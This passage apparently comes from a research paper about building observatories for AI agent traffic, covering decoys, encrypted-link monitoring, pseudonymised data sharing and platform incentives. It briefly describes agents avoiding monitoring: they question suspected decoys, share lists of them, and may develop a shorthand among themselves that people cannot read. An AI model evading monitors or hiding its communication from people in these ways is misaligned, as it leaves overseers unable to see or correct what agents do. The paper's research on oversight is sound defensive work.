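Encryption rules out a useful equivalent of the transit telescope. Kovrr's *OTel Report 2026* (2026) points out that a monitor on a network link between an agent and a model records the same encrypted connection whether the agent goes on to summarise a document or read a file of passwords. (Kovrr, which has products to sell, is arguing for recording agents' actions directly.) Decoys and platforms don't have this problem, because they are parties to the conversation and receive the decrypted text.

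Even the decrypted text may not explain much. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Runtime Telemetry System*, an informational draft for Internet engineers, that existing monitoring systems reveal little about agents' reasoning. Reid and colleagues add that agents may gradually develop a shorthand among themselves that people can't read. An observatory might then have only the counts to analyze.

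Counts also reveal private information. If a company's purchasing agent suddenly exchanges hundreds of messages with one supplier, a competitor could guess that they are negotiating. The usual remedy is to replace each address with a pseudonym and restrict who may use the data. *Zero Botnets* (2022) recommends CAIDA's arrangement, which gives registered researchers anonymised packet headers for an agreed purpose. Lockton and colleagues also say that disguising addresses is not enough without legal agreements. However, pseudonyms make it harder to send warnings. A telescope operator can look up and warn the owner of an infected address, but a researcher with only pseudonyms would need help from whoever holds the key.

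Telescope operators don't need consent because nobody has legitimate business with an empty address. Hammouchi and Lenzini argue similarly that InferD places no burden on anyone who isn't already scanning or trying to break in. This argument works for an unadvertised server but not for decoys listed in a directory, where an honest travel agent might send one a customer's passport number and wait for a booking that the decoy will never make. The operators would have to discard such data and reply quickly that the service is unavailable, which would make the decoys easier to recognise.

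### Evasion and unwilling operators

Some scanners seem to avoid the San Diego telescope, and decoys for AI agents would be easier to avoid, because agents can question a suspected decoy and share lists of the ones they have found. Better identity checks would improve a collector's data but make decoys even easier to avoid. Reid and colleagues suggest giving each person at most one basic credential and linking every agent to the person responsible. That would expose someone running thousands of fake accounts, but it would expose a research group running 400 decoys just as clearly.

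The main difficulty in building a collector for AI agents would be persuading companies to take part. A network that feeds a route collector sends routes it already shares with its neighbours, while an agent platform would hand over records that nobody outside the company has now. Those records might also show that its own agents had caused harm. In return, a platform could learn about a problem elsewhere before it reached its own customers, but it would get this benefit without contributing unless only contributors had access. Route collectors take little effort to feed and are useful to operators, yet after more than 25 years under 2% of networks contribute to the two main platforms.

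Agents' messages would be easier to collect than routes in one respect, because the platform at either end could report a message. If a random share f of platforms contributed, and each message went between two randomly chosen platforms, the collector would receive records of a fraction 1 − (1 − f)² of all messages. That is about 4% of messages if 2% of platforms contributed, and 75% if half did.

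Real traffic is very uneven, which may help. On each of the two blockchains that Ling and colleagues studied, one company relayed most of the x402 payments. If messages between agents are as concentrated, a feed from a few large platforms could cover most of them, much as filters at the 40 best-connected providers had most of the effect in the worm simulations. But those platforms would also have the most customers to protect and the most incidents to explain. Unless a law or contract required them to contribute, any one of them could refuse or withdraw and leave a large gap.
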